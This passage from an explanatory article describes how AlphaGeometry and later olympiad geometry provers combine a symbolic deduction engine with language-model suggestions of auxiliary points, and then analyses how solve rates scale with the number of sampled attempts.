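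The engine alternates between the rules and the algebra. If a rule shows that two lines are parallel, the engine adds an equation to the algebra, and it passes any equality that the algebra yields back to the rules. The process usually ends within seconds, or a few minutes at most. In a log that Google DeepMind published with AlphaGeometry's code, the engine alone finds a 37-step proof of the first problem of the 2000 IMO after five rounds.

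DDAR also draws the diagram with random coordinates. It uses the drawing to check conditions that its facts can't express, such as whether two triangles have the same orientation, and to check that the goal is true before trying to prove it. If the goal is false in the drawing, DDAR tries new coordinates.

The engine can't introduce new points. Each rule's conclusion involves only points that appear in its conditions, and the algebra only combines existing unknowns. The engine therefore always stops, since a fixed number of points allows only a limited number of facts. If a proof needs a point that isn't in the problem, something else has to add it.

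### The triangle with two equal sides

In Trinh and colleagues' triangle with *AB* equal to *AC*, the goal of equal angles at *B* and *C* becomes an equation between slopes:

$$s(BC) - s(AB) = s(AC) - s(BC).$$

The premise gives the engine only one equation, log *AB* = log *AC*. In the illustration, no rule connects this equation about lengths to the goal, which is about slopes, so the engine stops.

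Once the model has added *D*, the midpoint of *BC*, a rule makes the angles of triangles *ABD* and *ACD* equal. The triangles are mirror images, so the turn from *AB* to *BD* equals the turn from *CD* to *AC*:

$$s(BD) - s(AB) = s(AC) - s(CD).$$

Because *B*, *D* and *C* lie on one line, *s*(*BD*) and *s*(*CD*) both equal *s*(*BC*). Substituting this gives the goal.

The real engine could prove this theorem in one step, without the midpoint, because one of its rules is that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. This is rule 13 in Newclid's numbering, and LMCRC, the Huawei research centre that maintains Newclid, attributes rules 0 to 42 to the original AlphaGeometry. The example only illustrates the loop.

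### Training data from random diagrams

The model has to learn which points are worth adding, but very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read. Trinh and colleagues therefore generated their own. A program draws a diagram with many points, works out which facts follow, and then hides some of the points that the proofs used. This is like writing a factoring exercise by multiplying 89 by 97 and asking someone else for the factors.

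The program builds each diagram one object at a time, choosing at random from a fixed list of actions. An action might place a new point on an existing line or at the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. Building the diagram this way prevents the premises from contradicting each other. The team generated nearly a billion sets of premises and took none from human problems.

DDAR then derives the closure of each set and records which earlier facts each new fact came from. Any fact in the closure can serve as the conclusion of a theorem. A procedure called traceback finds the proof by following these records from the conclusion back to the premises, keeping only the steps and premises needed to prove the conclusion.

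Traceback has to find a short route, or the proofs would fill up with detours. If the engine knows that *a* = *b*, *b* = *c*, *c* = *d* and *a* = *d*, for instance, a proof that uses *a* = *d* should cite it directly. For algebraic steps, the program looks for the smallest number of known equations that combine into the target. If the rows of a matrix *A* hold the known equations and *t* holds the coefficients of the target, it solves

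$$\min_{x,y} \sum_i (x_i + y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A^{\mathsf T}(x - y) = t,$$

where the whole numbers *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> count how often to add or subtract equation *i*. In the example with two lines perpendicular to *EF*, the answer is to add one equation and subtract the other, for a total of 2.

At this point each theorem still lists every point its proof used, so the model would have nothing to invent. The team's main idea, the dependency difference, is to find the premises that the proof needs but that aren't needed to draw the points in the conclusion. The program moves these premises out of the problem and into the proof, as auxiliary constructions.

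Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle *ABC* in which the heights from *B* and *C* meet at *H*. The proof that *HA* is perpendicular to *BC* uses the points *D* and *E* where the two heights meet the opposite sides. But *H* can be defined without them, as the point where *BH* is perpendicular to *AC* and *CH* is perpendicular to *AB*. The training example therefore gives a problem about *A*, *B*, *C* and *H* only, and a proof that begins by adding *D* and *E*. The program that drew the diagram did not choose *D* and *E* to help with a proof, and their usefulness became clear only once the proof was finished.

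Even after traceback, some proofs contain unnecessary added points. To remove them, the program drops each subset of the added points in turn and reruns the engine to check whether the conclusion still follows. With three added points, that takes seven reruns.

The process ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours, which is about 820 years of work for one processor. It produced roughly 500 million examples, and removing duplicates left 100 million different theorems with proofs. About nine million of them include an auxiliary construction.

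Most of these theorems have short proofs. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the olympiad problems in its test. None of those test problems appeared among the 100 million theorems, but nearly 20 problems from an older collection of mostly moderate difficulty did. This suggests that generating theorems at random covers common textbook theorems better than olympiad ones.

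The team wrote each example as a line of text with the premises, the conclusion and the proof, in that order. They trained a language model on all 100 million examples, then fine-tuned it on the nine million with constructions. The model has a vocabulary of 757 tokens and 151 million parameters, about 1/270 as many as AlphaCode's largest model. Its training data contained no ordinary English and no proofs written by people.

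Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* likens this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. But AlphaZero kept learning from its own games, whereas AlphaGeometry learns only from theorems that the engine had already proved, not from its own attempts at hard problems.

### The search

On harder problems, the model writes one more construction each time the engine fails, up to 16 in all. The model's input includes the problem and the points added so far, but not the facts the engine has derived.

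Google DeepMind's log also covers a full run on the theorem about the three heights of a triangle. *D* is the point where the heights from *B* and *C* meet. The engine alone stops without a proof after two rounds, in less than a fiftieth of a second. The model then suggests two ways to construct a new point *E*. One puts it where *AC* crosses *BD*, and the other puts it at distance *AB* from *C* and *AC* from *B*. The engine tries the crossing point first because the model gives it the higher score, −1.10 against −1.19.

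With that point, the engine finishes the proof in about a tenth of a second. *E* is the foot of the height from *B*, so *BE* and *AC* meet at a right angle. Triangles *BEA* and *CED* then have equal angles, which gives *EB* : *EC* = *EA* : *ED*. Rearranging that ratio shows that triangles *BEC* and *AED* also have the same shape. Since *BE* is perpendicular to *AE*, the matching sides *BC* and *AD* are perpendicular too, which is the goal. The engine, rather than the model, wrote all nine steps of the proof.

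This run used lightweight settings. For the olympiad problems, Trinh and colleagues used a much larger beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions at each step. A partial solution is the problem together with the points added so far. The model writes 32 constructions for each one, and the program keeps the 512 results with the best scores. The scores are based on the probability the model assigns to the constructions. A failed engine run can't help with the ranking because it doesn't show how close it came to the goal.

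From the third step on, each step can give 512 × 32 = 16,384 new diagrams. Over 16 steps, the engine may have to test a little over 230,000 diagrams for one problem, about a quarter of AlphaCode's maximum of a million programs. With a beam of 8 instead of 512, AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the 30 test problems.

Trinh and Luong quote the Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu, who compared olympiad geometry to chess because each position offers only a fairly small number of sensible moves. That would explain how a model can manage with 32 suggestions per diagram when the number of possible choices is, in principle, infinite.

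AlphaGeometry differs most from AlphaCode in how little harm a mistake does. AlphaCode's model writes every line of its program, and one wrong line can make the whole program fail. A useless point in AlphaGeometry slows the engine down, but the engine can still derive every fact it could before, and the program deletes the point from the finished proof. AlphaGeometry's candidates can also build on each other, because a second construction starts from the diagram that the first one left, whereas AlphaCode's million programs are separate attempts.

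The model learned to write deductions during pre-training because its training text contained full proofs. In the search, however, it writes only constructions, and the engine makes the deductions.

### Thirty olympiad problems

The main test, IMO-AG-30, has 30 problems dating from 2000 to 2022. According to Sicca and colleagues, they come from 27 original problems, three of which Trinh and colleagues split in two. For example, the first problem of 2008 asks for a proof that six points lie on one circle. The test has one problem about four of the points and another about a different four. AlphaGeometry solved only one of the two, so it earned a point for an olympiad problem that it hadn't fully solved.

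The team compared AlphaGeometry with nine other solvers and also trained two reduced versions of it:

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs in English | 0 |
| Full-angle method, an older search method | 2 |
| Gröbner bases, an algebraic method | 4 |
| Geometric rules without the linear algebra | 7 |
| Geometric rules with hand-written recipes for extra points | 9 |
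| Wu's method, an algebraic method | 10 |
| DDAR alone | 14 |
| DDAR with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| DDAR with hand-written recipes for extra points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pre-training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Geometric rules alone solved 7 problems. DDAR, which adds linear algebra to those rules, solved 14 without a language model. That beat the score originally reported for Wu's method, the best earlier solver, though Sicca and colleagues cite a later test that raised the Wu score to 15. Adding AlphaGeometry's language model to DDAR solved another 11 problems.

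GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model, made errors of grammar and meaning throughout the proofs it wrote itself. When it only proposed points for DDAR, the engine solved 15 problems, one more than it solved alone. Hand-written recipes for choosing points raised the total to 18. To make the comparison fair, Trinh and colleagues ran the recipes on 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half. A language model may not be needed to choose good points, however. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a later prover, HAGeo, that uses fixed heuristics instead and reaches gold-medal level.

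The two reduced versions suggest that both stages of training helped. Without pre-training, the model learned only from the nine million proofs with constructions and solved four fewer problems. Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained to predict the engine's deductions is better at proposing points the engine can use. Part of the gap may come from shorter training, since this version trained for one million steps instead of eleven million. AlphaGeometry also solved 21 problems when trained with the full procedure on only a fifth of the data.

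On a larger, generally easier set of 231 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 228 and DDAR alone solved 198. The set comes from the same older collection in which the team found nearly 20 problems that were also in the training data.

### Comparing the score with people

Trinh and Luong report that the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30 problems. The team calculated this by dividing each contestant's mark on a problem by the maximum of seven and counting the result as a fraction of a solved problem, so a mark of four counts as 0.57. Someone who scored four on all 30 problems would get credit for about 17 without having completed any, while a machine gets either one or zero for each problem.

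AlphaGeometry's score of 25 is close to the gold medallists' average, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable because contestants read the problems in ordinary language, while AlphaGeometry received them translated into the engine's language. *AI for Mathematics* puts AlphaGeometry's performance at the level of a silver medallist.

Trinh and Luong say that AlphaGeometry solved its 25 problems within the olympiad's time limits, but the team calculated this afterwards. They ran the test with 10,000 processors shared across all 30 problems, and used the recorded running times to work out how much hardware each problem would need to finish in time. Google DeepMind puts this at four graphics processors and 250 ordinary ones.

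AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems in each of the 2000 and 2015 olympiads. Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, reviewed these solutions and recommended full marks. That score, 14 points out of 42, was enough for a bronze medal in either year without attempting the other four problems. Chen noted that the system "uses classical geometry rules with angles and similar triangles just as students do". Expert marking covered only those two years. Sicca and colleagues later found that AlphaGeometry's proof of the second problem from 2009 is correct for only one of the two possible positions of an added point.

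AlphaGeometry's proofs tend to be long because it works with simpler tools than people do. Of the problems it solved, the three on which contestants scored lowest have the longest proofs. Among the easier problems, those with an average mark above 3.5, proof length is almost uncorrelated with how hard people found the problem.

### The five unsolved problems

AlphaGeometry missed five problems, and better suggestions from the model would clearly have been enough to solve only one of them, the second problem of 2019. The engine finished that proof once the team had supplied three points by hand.

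Sicca and colleagues studied the other four. They proved the whole 2008 problem by adding four points, but the half about six points also needed two simple facts about circles that the original rules lacked. One is that if three points on a circle are equally far from some point, so is any fourth point on the circle.

AlphaGeometry could not have proved two of the problems, whatever points it added. The third problem of 2021 has a point *D* inside a triangle, and the engine's language has no way to state "inside". If *D* lies outside, all the other premises can still hold but the conclusion is false, so a sound engine can't prove the theorem from the premises it is given. The sixth problem of 2008 has a similar gap. It concerns two circles whose four common tangent lines cross at six points. The theorem is true for only one of those crossings, and the engine has no facts that distinguish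 it from the others.

Sicca and colleagues tried adding many extra points to the sixth problem of 2011, without success. The official solution defines a point in a new way and then proves that it is the same as a point already in the problem. DDAR can't do this, because it doesn't allow two points in the same position and has no rule for concluding that two points are identical.

### A premise that the proof didn't need

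Traceback, which the team built to make training data, also runs on the proofs that AlphaGeometry finds. On the first problem of the 2004 olympiad, it showed that the system's proof never used one of the premises. In that problem, the circle with diameter *BC* cuts the sides *AB* and *AC* of a triangle *ABC* at *M* and *N*, and *O* is the midpoint of *BC*. The lines that bisect angles *BAC* and *MON* meet at *R*. The task is to prove that the circles through *B*, *M*, *R* and through *C*, *N*, *R* share a point *P* on the side *BC*.

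AlphaGeometry's proof doesn't need *O* to be the midpoint of *BC*. It relies instead on *O* being equally far from *M* and *N*, which means that *R* lies on the circle through *A*, *M* and *N*. A classical theorem about three circles through the corners of a triangle then puts *P* on the line *BC*.

The olympiad problem requires *P* to lie between *B* and *C*, but the translated version asks only that the three points be on one line, and the more general theorem guarantees no more than that.

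## How did later geometry provers extend AlphaGeometry?

Most of AlphaGeometry's five failures came from gaps in its language or its engine's rules. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solves all five problems. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind rebuilt the language, engine, model and search. They tested the new system on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, splitting some in two to make 50. AlphaGeometry solves 27 of the 50, and AlphaGeometry2 solves 42.

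### A language for moving points

The first system had nine kinds of fact, such as equal lengths or four points on a circle, and could express 66% of the 50 problems. (Trinh and colleagues' figure of 75% left out combinatorial problems.) Some of the problems it couldn't express involve movement, such as proving that a point *Z* stays on some fixed line while another point *X* travels around a circle. The new language uses a star for each fixed point that the problem doesn't name, so "coll z \* \* : x" means that *Z* stays on a fixed line as *X* moves.

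The model needs training examples of such theorems, so the program that draws random diagrams now records which points control each point's movement. If *A* is the midpoint of *BC* and *D* is the midpoint of *AC*, then *B* and *C* control *D*. Suppose the engine proves that a point *Z* lies on the circle through *P*, *Q* and *R*, and another point controls *Z* but not *P*, *Q* or *R*. Moving that point moves *Z* but not the circle, so the program can record the theorem that *Z* moves on a fixed circle.

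AlphaGeometry2 can also express linear equations, such as two angles adding up to 180 degrees, and questions that ask for the size of an angle. It can require a point to meet three or more conditions at once, where the first system allowed two. Together, these additions raise the coverage to 88%, or 44 of the 50 problems. The other six involve inequalities, non-linear equations, solid geometry or a variable number of points.

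### Two names for one point

Unlike the first engine, the new one can prove that two points are the same, as the official solution to the sixth problem of 2011 does. Chervonyi and colleagues give an example in which two lines *a* and *b* cross at *X*, and the goal is to prove that *X* lies on a circle ω. AlphaGeometry2 can do it in four steps:

1. The language model proposes a new point *X*′ where line *a* meets ω.
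2. The engine proves that *X*′ lies on line *b*. This can be much easier than the original goal, because *X*′ is on the circle by definition and the engine can use facts about angles in a circle.
3. Both *X* and *X*′ now lie on *a* and on *b*. Two different lines cross only once, so *X* and *X*′ are the same point.
4. Since *X*′ lies on ω, so does *X*.

AlphaGeometry2 used this method on a problem from the shortlist of proposals for the 2009 olympiad. In a triangle *ABC*, *I* is the centre of the inscribed circle, and *X*, *Y* and *Z* are the centres of the inscribed circles of triangles *BIC*, *CIA* and *AIB*. The task is to prove that if *XYZ* is equilateral, so is *ABC*. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation or contradiction, and expected the system to fail. It added 13 points and found a proof using angles and ratios. One of the added points is the reflection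 of *Z* in the line *BI*, and the engine proves that this point is the same as *X*.

### A faster engine

To find similar triangles, the new engine goes through the ordered triples of points once, works out the shape of each triangle and stores it in a hash table under a key calculated from that shape. Similar triangles get the same key, so the engine finds them when a key repeats, without comparing triangles in pairs. It finds circles in the same way, by storing each segment *AB* and third point *X* under the angle *AXB*. If another point *Y* gives the same angle for *AB*, then *A*, *B*, *X* and *Y* lie on one circle.

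The keys are algebraic expressions, because keys measured from the drawing would lead the engine to treat unproved facts as proved. The engine reduces every angle to a standard form, and two angles get the same key only if the known facts make them equal. For example, when *AB* and *CD* are both perpendicular to *EF*, their slopes both reduce to *s*(*EF*) + π/2.

The team also rewrote the slowest part of the algebra in C++. To compare the engines, they used 25 IMO problems that neither can solve without extra points, so that each run lasts until the engine has derived everything it can. Over 50 runs, the old engine took about 1,180 seconds on average and the new one took 3.4. Without a language model, the new engine solves only slightly more of the 50 problems than the old one, 16 instead of 14.

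The speed also helps generate training data. To remove unnecessary points, the first system ran the engine once for every subset of points, which would take about a million runs for 20 points. AlphaGeometry2 removes one point at a time and leaves it out if the engine can still prove the conclusion, which takes 20 runs. The remaining set may not be the smallest possible, but the proof needs every point in it. The team used this method to generate about 300 million theorems from diagrams up to twice as large as before. Half of the theorems need an auxiliary construction, compared with 9% in the first system's data.

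### Showing the model what the engine has found

AlphaGeometry2 adds the engine's findings, which the first system's model never received, to the model's input. The text that holds them is called the analysis string. It lists three groups of facts:

- those that the engine can derive from the premises;
- those that it can derive only if it also assumes the goal;
- those that are true in the drawing but that it can't derive either way.

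The theorem that the three heights of a triangle meet at one point shows how the second group can help. The heights from *B* and *C* meet at *D*, and the goal is to prove that *AD* is perpendicular to *BC*. If the engine assumes the goal, it can derive that the angle between *AD* and *BD* equals the angle between *BC* and *AC*. It can't derive this equality from the premises alone, but the equality would complete the proof because *BD* is perpendicular to *AC*. The model can therefore look for a point to add that would make the equality provable. The proof isn't circular, because the assumption only produces these hints and the engine must still derive the goal from the premises.

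### Search trees that share facts

AlphaGeometry ran one beam search per problem, but AlphaGeometry2 runs several different ones in parallel. One adds a single point at a time, as before. Another can add any number of points at once. A third makes the model begin equally often with each type of construction. AlphaGeometry2 also runs a narrow search that goes ten steps deep and a wide one that goes four.

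When a construction doesn't lead to the goal, the engine has still derived new facts from it, and the program saves some of them in a database that all the trees share. It saves only facts about the points of the original problem. These hold in every tree, even if the engine needed an extra point to prove them, because adding a point doesn't change the rest of the diagram. A fact that mentions an added point would be useless in a tree that hasn't added that point or has given its name to a different one.

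Suppose a proof depends on two such facts, each requiring its own extra point. A single beam search has to add both points on the same branch, and that branch has to rank high enough to be kept after the first point fails to solve the problem. With a shared database, one tree can prove the first fact and another the second, and any tree can then use both.

The trees also use several language models. The team trained some only on theorems from the engine and one first on general mathematical text, while others also received a picture of the diagram. Neither the pictures nor the general mathematics improved a model used alone, but these models suggest slightly different points, so adding them improved the full system. A single tree of the old type solves 38 of the 50 problems, and the full system solves 42.

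### The results

The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9 of the 50 problems, counting partial marks as fractions, as Trinh and colleagues did. AlphaGeometry2 failed on eight, including six that it can't express. The other two are the sixth problems of 2018 and 2023. Human solutions to these use advanced techniques such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. The engine has no rules for these techniques. Chervonyi and colleagues think it could manage without them in theory, but only with longer proofs and more added points. On 30 of the hardest shortlist problems, AlphaGeometry2 solved 20.

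AlphaGeometry2 took part in the 2024 IMO together with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

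That problem asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees. One of them is *KIL*, where *I* is the centre of the inscribed circle of a triangle *ABC*, and *K* and *L* are the midpoints of *AC* and *AB*. Few angles relate the midpoints to the centre of the inscribed circle, so human contestants typically turn to calculation. AlphaGeometry2 added one point *E* on the line *BI*, chosen so that *AEB* is a right angle. This puts *E* on the circle with diameter *AB*, whose centre is *L*, and so links *L* to the line *BI*. The engine then completed the proof with similar triangles. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave the proof full marks.

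### TongGeometry and Seed-Geometry

TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, solved all 30 problems of the original test in late 2024. According to *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, it differs from AlphaGeometry in how it generates theorems, using statistics from 196 olympiad problems to build diagrams that resemble those in contests. In 30 days on 10,368 processor cores, about the same amount of computing as AlphaGeometry used, it found 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions, compared with AlphaGeometry's roughly nine million. The gap in variety is smaller, because the 6.7 billion theorems come from about 71 million different combinations of a problem and its added points. The team proposed ten of the theorems to real competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a Beijing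 contest that is a qualifier for the Chinese national team, and two reached the shortlist of an American olympiad.

TongGeometry also ranks partial solutions differently. One model proposes constructions, and a second, called a value model, estimates how many steps remain. The system solved all 30 problems with the value model and 28 without it, while the engine alone solved 18. TongGeometry needed at most 38 minutes per problem on a computer with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card.

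On a second set of 225 problems, TongGeometry solved 183 and AlphaGeometry 102. This comparison favours TongGeometry because the set comes from the olympiad problems whose statistics guided its data generation, although none were in its training data.

*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, ByteDance's further development of the design. Its C++ engine runs about 100 times faster than TongGeometry's, and its language has single commands for some constructions that otherwise take many steps with ruler and compass. The team also trained a value model, but dropped it because its errors made results worse when the search was extensive. TongGeometry had tested its value model on a much smaller search, where an imprecise model may help more.

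Unlike AlphaGeometry2's model, Seed-Geometry's model receives the problem's premises but not the goal, because the team found that this made both training and solving easier. The system solved 43 of the 50 problems, including three that AlphaGeometry2 missed. Among those three were the two that seemed to call for advanced techniques. Seed-Geometry failed on two problems that require a calculation.

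*Seed-Prover* also reports that Seed-Geometry solved 22 of 39 hard shortlist problems, compared with 19 for AlphaGeometry2. However, AlphaGeometry2 has no published result for ten of the 39, and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those ten. Seed-Geometry therefore solved at most 19 of the 29 problems for which both have results, no more than AlphaGeometry2 did.

### A model that proposes steps as well as points

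*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents InternGeometry, which replaces the beam search with a long exchange between a general language model and an engine. At each turn, the model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes a fact for the engine to prove. It receives the engine's reply before its next turn, and a program condenses the earlier turns into a short record. One attempt may last 200 turns. The model did significantly worse when it could only add points.

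The model was trained by reinforcement learning and earned a reward for adding a point only if the whole proof succeeded and used that point. The training program also matched the difficulty of new problems to the model's current ability, measuring difficulty by the number of steps in the engine's proof.

InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, with up to 256 attempts at each. It solved every problem that AlphaGeometry2's language can express and missed the six that the language can't. It was trained on only about 13,000 geometry examples, compared with AlphaGeometry2's 300 million. But it started from a model with 32 billion parameters that could already reason about mathematics, so it had learned from more than those examples.

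| System | Engine alone, of 30 | Full system, of 30 | Full system, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 25 | 27 |
| TongGeometry | 18 | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | – | – | 43 |
| InternGeometry | – | – | 44 |
| Average gold medallist | – | 25.9 | 40.9 |

Training on a small set can also work with the older kind of search. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100,000 synthetic problems and used in a beam search. The system often added different points from AlphaGeometry and found shorter proofs. Given only instructions, the general models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly solved problems that need at most one added point.

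### From English to a proof

For all the scores in the table, people first translated the problems into the engine's language. Chervonyi and colleagues also tried to automate this step. They translated several dozen problems by hand and gave them to Gemini as examples. For each new problem, Gemini wrote five translations and combined them into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones.

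The engine also needs a drawing, which is hard to make when a point has to meet more than two conditions. An example is a triangle whose inscribed circle has its centre *I* twice as far from *A* as from *B*. The program turns each condition *c* into a function *f*<sub>*c*</sub> of all the coordinates **x** that is zero when the condition holds, such as |*IA*| − 2|*IB*|. It then moves the points so as to make this sum small:

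$$\sum_{c} f_c(\mathbf{x})^2 \;+\; \sum_{A \neq B} \frac{1}{|AB|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The second sum, in which ε is a small constant, keeps the points apart. Without it, the program could meet every equal-length condition by putting all the points in one place. Further terms deal with the order of points and keep the coordinates from growing too large. The program starts from ten arrangements, keeps those that come close to meeting the conditions, and refines them with a more precise method. It found drawings for 43 of the 44 problems within an hour.

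At the 2025 IMO, the combined system solved the geometry problem from its English text in 20 seconds. Seed-Geometry took two seconds, but only after a person had translated the problem. *Aristotle* (2025) notes that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached gold-medal scores. They needed no translation and wrote their solutions in ordinary language, but human judges had to check them.

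A bad translation can be hard to notice. The phrase "*D* lies on *BC*" may mean that *D* is anywhere on the line, on the segment between *B* and *C*, or strictly between them, and a human reader settles this by looking at the diagram. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) translated 43 IMO geometry problems into Lean. A language model writes each problem in a simple intermediate language, and a fixed program converts this into Lean. Another language model then compares the result with the English and sends poor versions back for repair.

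All 43 translations were valid Lean, but the system's prover proved only 29 of them. For each of the other 14 it found a counterexample, a specific diagram that meets all the premises but not the conclusion. The olympiad theorems are true, so these translations had to be wrong. After experts corrected them, the prover proved all 14. It also proved the second problem of the 2026 IMO from a Lean statement that the fixed program produced from the intermediate language. People still had to check the proved translations, because a faulty translation can turn a problem into a different theorem that is also true.

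## How much does drawing more candidates help?

Each extra candidate helps less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. How fast the benefit fades depends on *p*, the chance that a single sample is right. If the samples are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k \approx 1 - e^{-pk}.$$

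The approximation is good when *p* is small. It depends only on the product *pk*, so a model that is ten times as likely to solve a problem with each sample needs a tenth as many samples.

If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 tries on average, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% with 10,000 samples, 63% with 100,000 and over 99.9% with a million. Most of the rise happens within a fairly narrow range of sample counts, since going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many samples.

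The formula also applies to AlphaCode's randomly tagged prompts, with *p* averaged over all the tags. In practice, it is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the dependence between a model's attempts at the same problem and found it was near zero.

### A test with easy and hard problems

A set of contest problems contains very different values of *p*. Imagine six problems that a model solves with probability 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. Adding up the six separate chances gives the number of problems it should solve on average:

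| Samples per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 4.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.63 |
| 10,000,000 | 6.00 |

Each tenfold increase in samples lets the model solve about one more problem, until it has solved them all. With 1,000 samples, the model almost certainly solves the two easiest problems and has a 63% chance on the third. With 10,000, it almost certainly solves three and has a 63% chance on the fourth. Researchers call this log-linear scaling, because the solve rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of *k*.

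A large test behaves the same way if its values of *p* spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest value *p*<sub>min</sub> and a highest value *p*<sub>max</sub>. Averaging the chance of success over all the problems gives

$$\frac{1}{\ln(p_{\max}/p_{\min})}\int_{p_{\min}}^{p_{\max}} \left(1-e^{-pk}\right)\frac{dp}{p} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln k + \ln p_{\max} + 0.577}{\ln(p_{\max}/p_{\min})},$$

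as long as *k* is well above 1/*p*<sub>max</sub> and well below 1/*p*<sub>min</sub>. Everything on the right except ln *k* is constant, so the result is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Bay and Yearick prove that putting a test's average *p* into the formula for a single problem gives too high a solve rate whenever the problems differ in difficulty. The six problems have an average *p* of about 1.9%, for which the formula gives a solve rate of 85% with 100 samples. The true rate is 29%, because almost all of the average comes from the easiest problem.

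### Ten thousand samples per problem

Real problems may not spread out so evenly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on real benchmarks by drawing 10,000 samples per problem from a range of openly available models. They measured coverage, another name for pass@k. Their tests included mathematics problems with a numerical or short answer, theorems to prove in Lean, and problems from AlphaCode's dataset, CodeContests.

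With the Llama 3 and Gemma models, the share of problems solved by at least one sample grew almost log-linearly with the number of samples, over several orders of magnitude. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, a model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since a sample counts as correct if its final answer is correct. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that a much stronger model gave to easier problems, and found it valid in over 90% of them.

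More samples didn't help every model. The eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems with 10,000 samples each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

A straight line can't continue past 100%, so the team fitted a curve that levels off:

$$\text{coverage} \approx \exp\left(-A\,k^{-\beta}\right),$$

where *A* and *β* are positive constants for each model and test. This matched most of their results, though not all. One of the clearest exceptions was a Llama 3 model on the Lean theorems.

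On any one problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with *k*, but the fitted curve approaches 100% much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. Each problem followed the exponential formula, and the slow approach appeared only in the average across problems.

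The spread of *p* explains this too. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to *k*<sup>−*β*</sup> if the number of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*<sup>*β*−1</sup>, and that, under mild conditions, no other spread gives this result. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally common, *β* is 1 and the unsolved share after *k* samples is 1/(*k* + 1), so doubling the samples roughly halves it. With *β* = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many samples. As *β* approaches 0, very hard problems become more common, and the spread approaches that of the six problems above, which is even on a logarithmic scale.

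*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of these curves from small experiments with the results of drawing 10,000 samples per problem. The usual method, fitting a power law to the first part of the curve, often missed badly because the hardest problems determine the curve at large *k* but hardly affect its beginning. Directly estimating how *p* varies across problems and using a larger share of the samples on hard problems gave better forecasts.

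*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that results with *n* samples per problem cannot fully determine solve rates beyond *n*, whatever the fitting method. Many different spreads of *p* would produce the same results with *n* samples but can lead to different solve rates with more. For example, if the model solves a problem once in 100,000 tries, 100 samples will all fail 99.9% of the time, just as they would on an impossible problem.

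### AlphaCode's curves

Li and colleagues measured how AlphaCode's solve rate grew with the number of samples when it could submit only ten programs per problem. These are the results on the 117 validation problems:

| Model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
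| 41 billion parameters, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The curves are roughly log-linear in the number of samples but flatten at the end. With clustering, the first two tenfold increases in samples raise the solve rate by 5.2 and 5.6 percentage points, and the third raises it by 2.4. That last gain is about three of the 117 problems, and it takes 900,000 more samples per problem.

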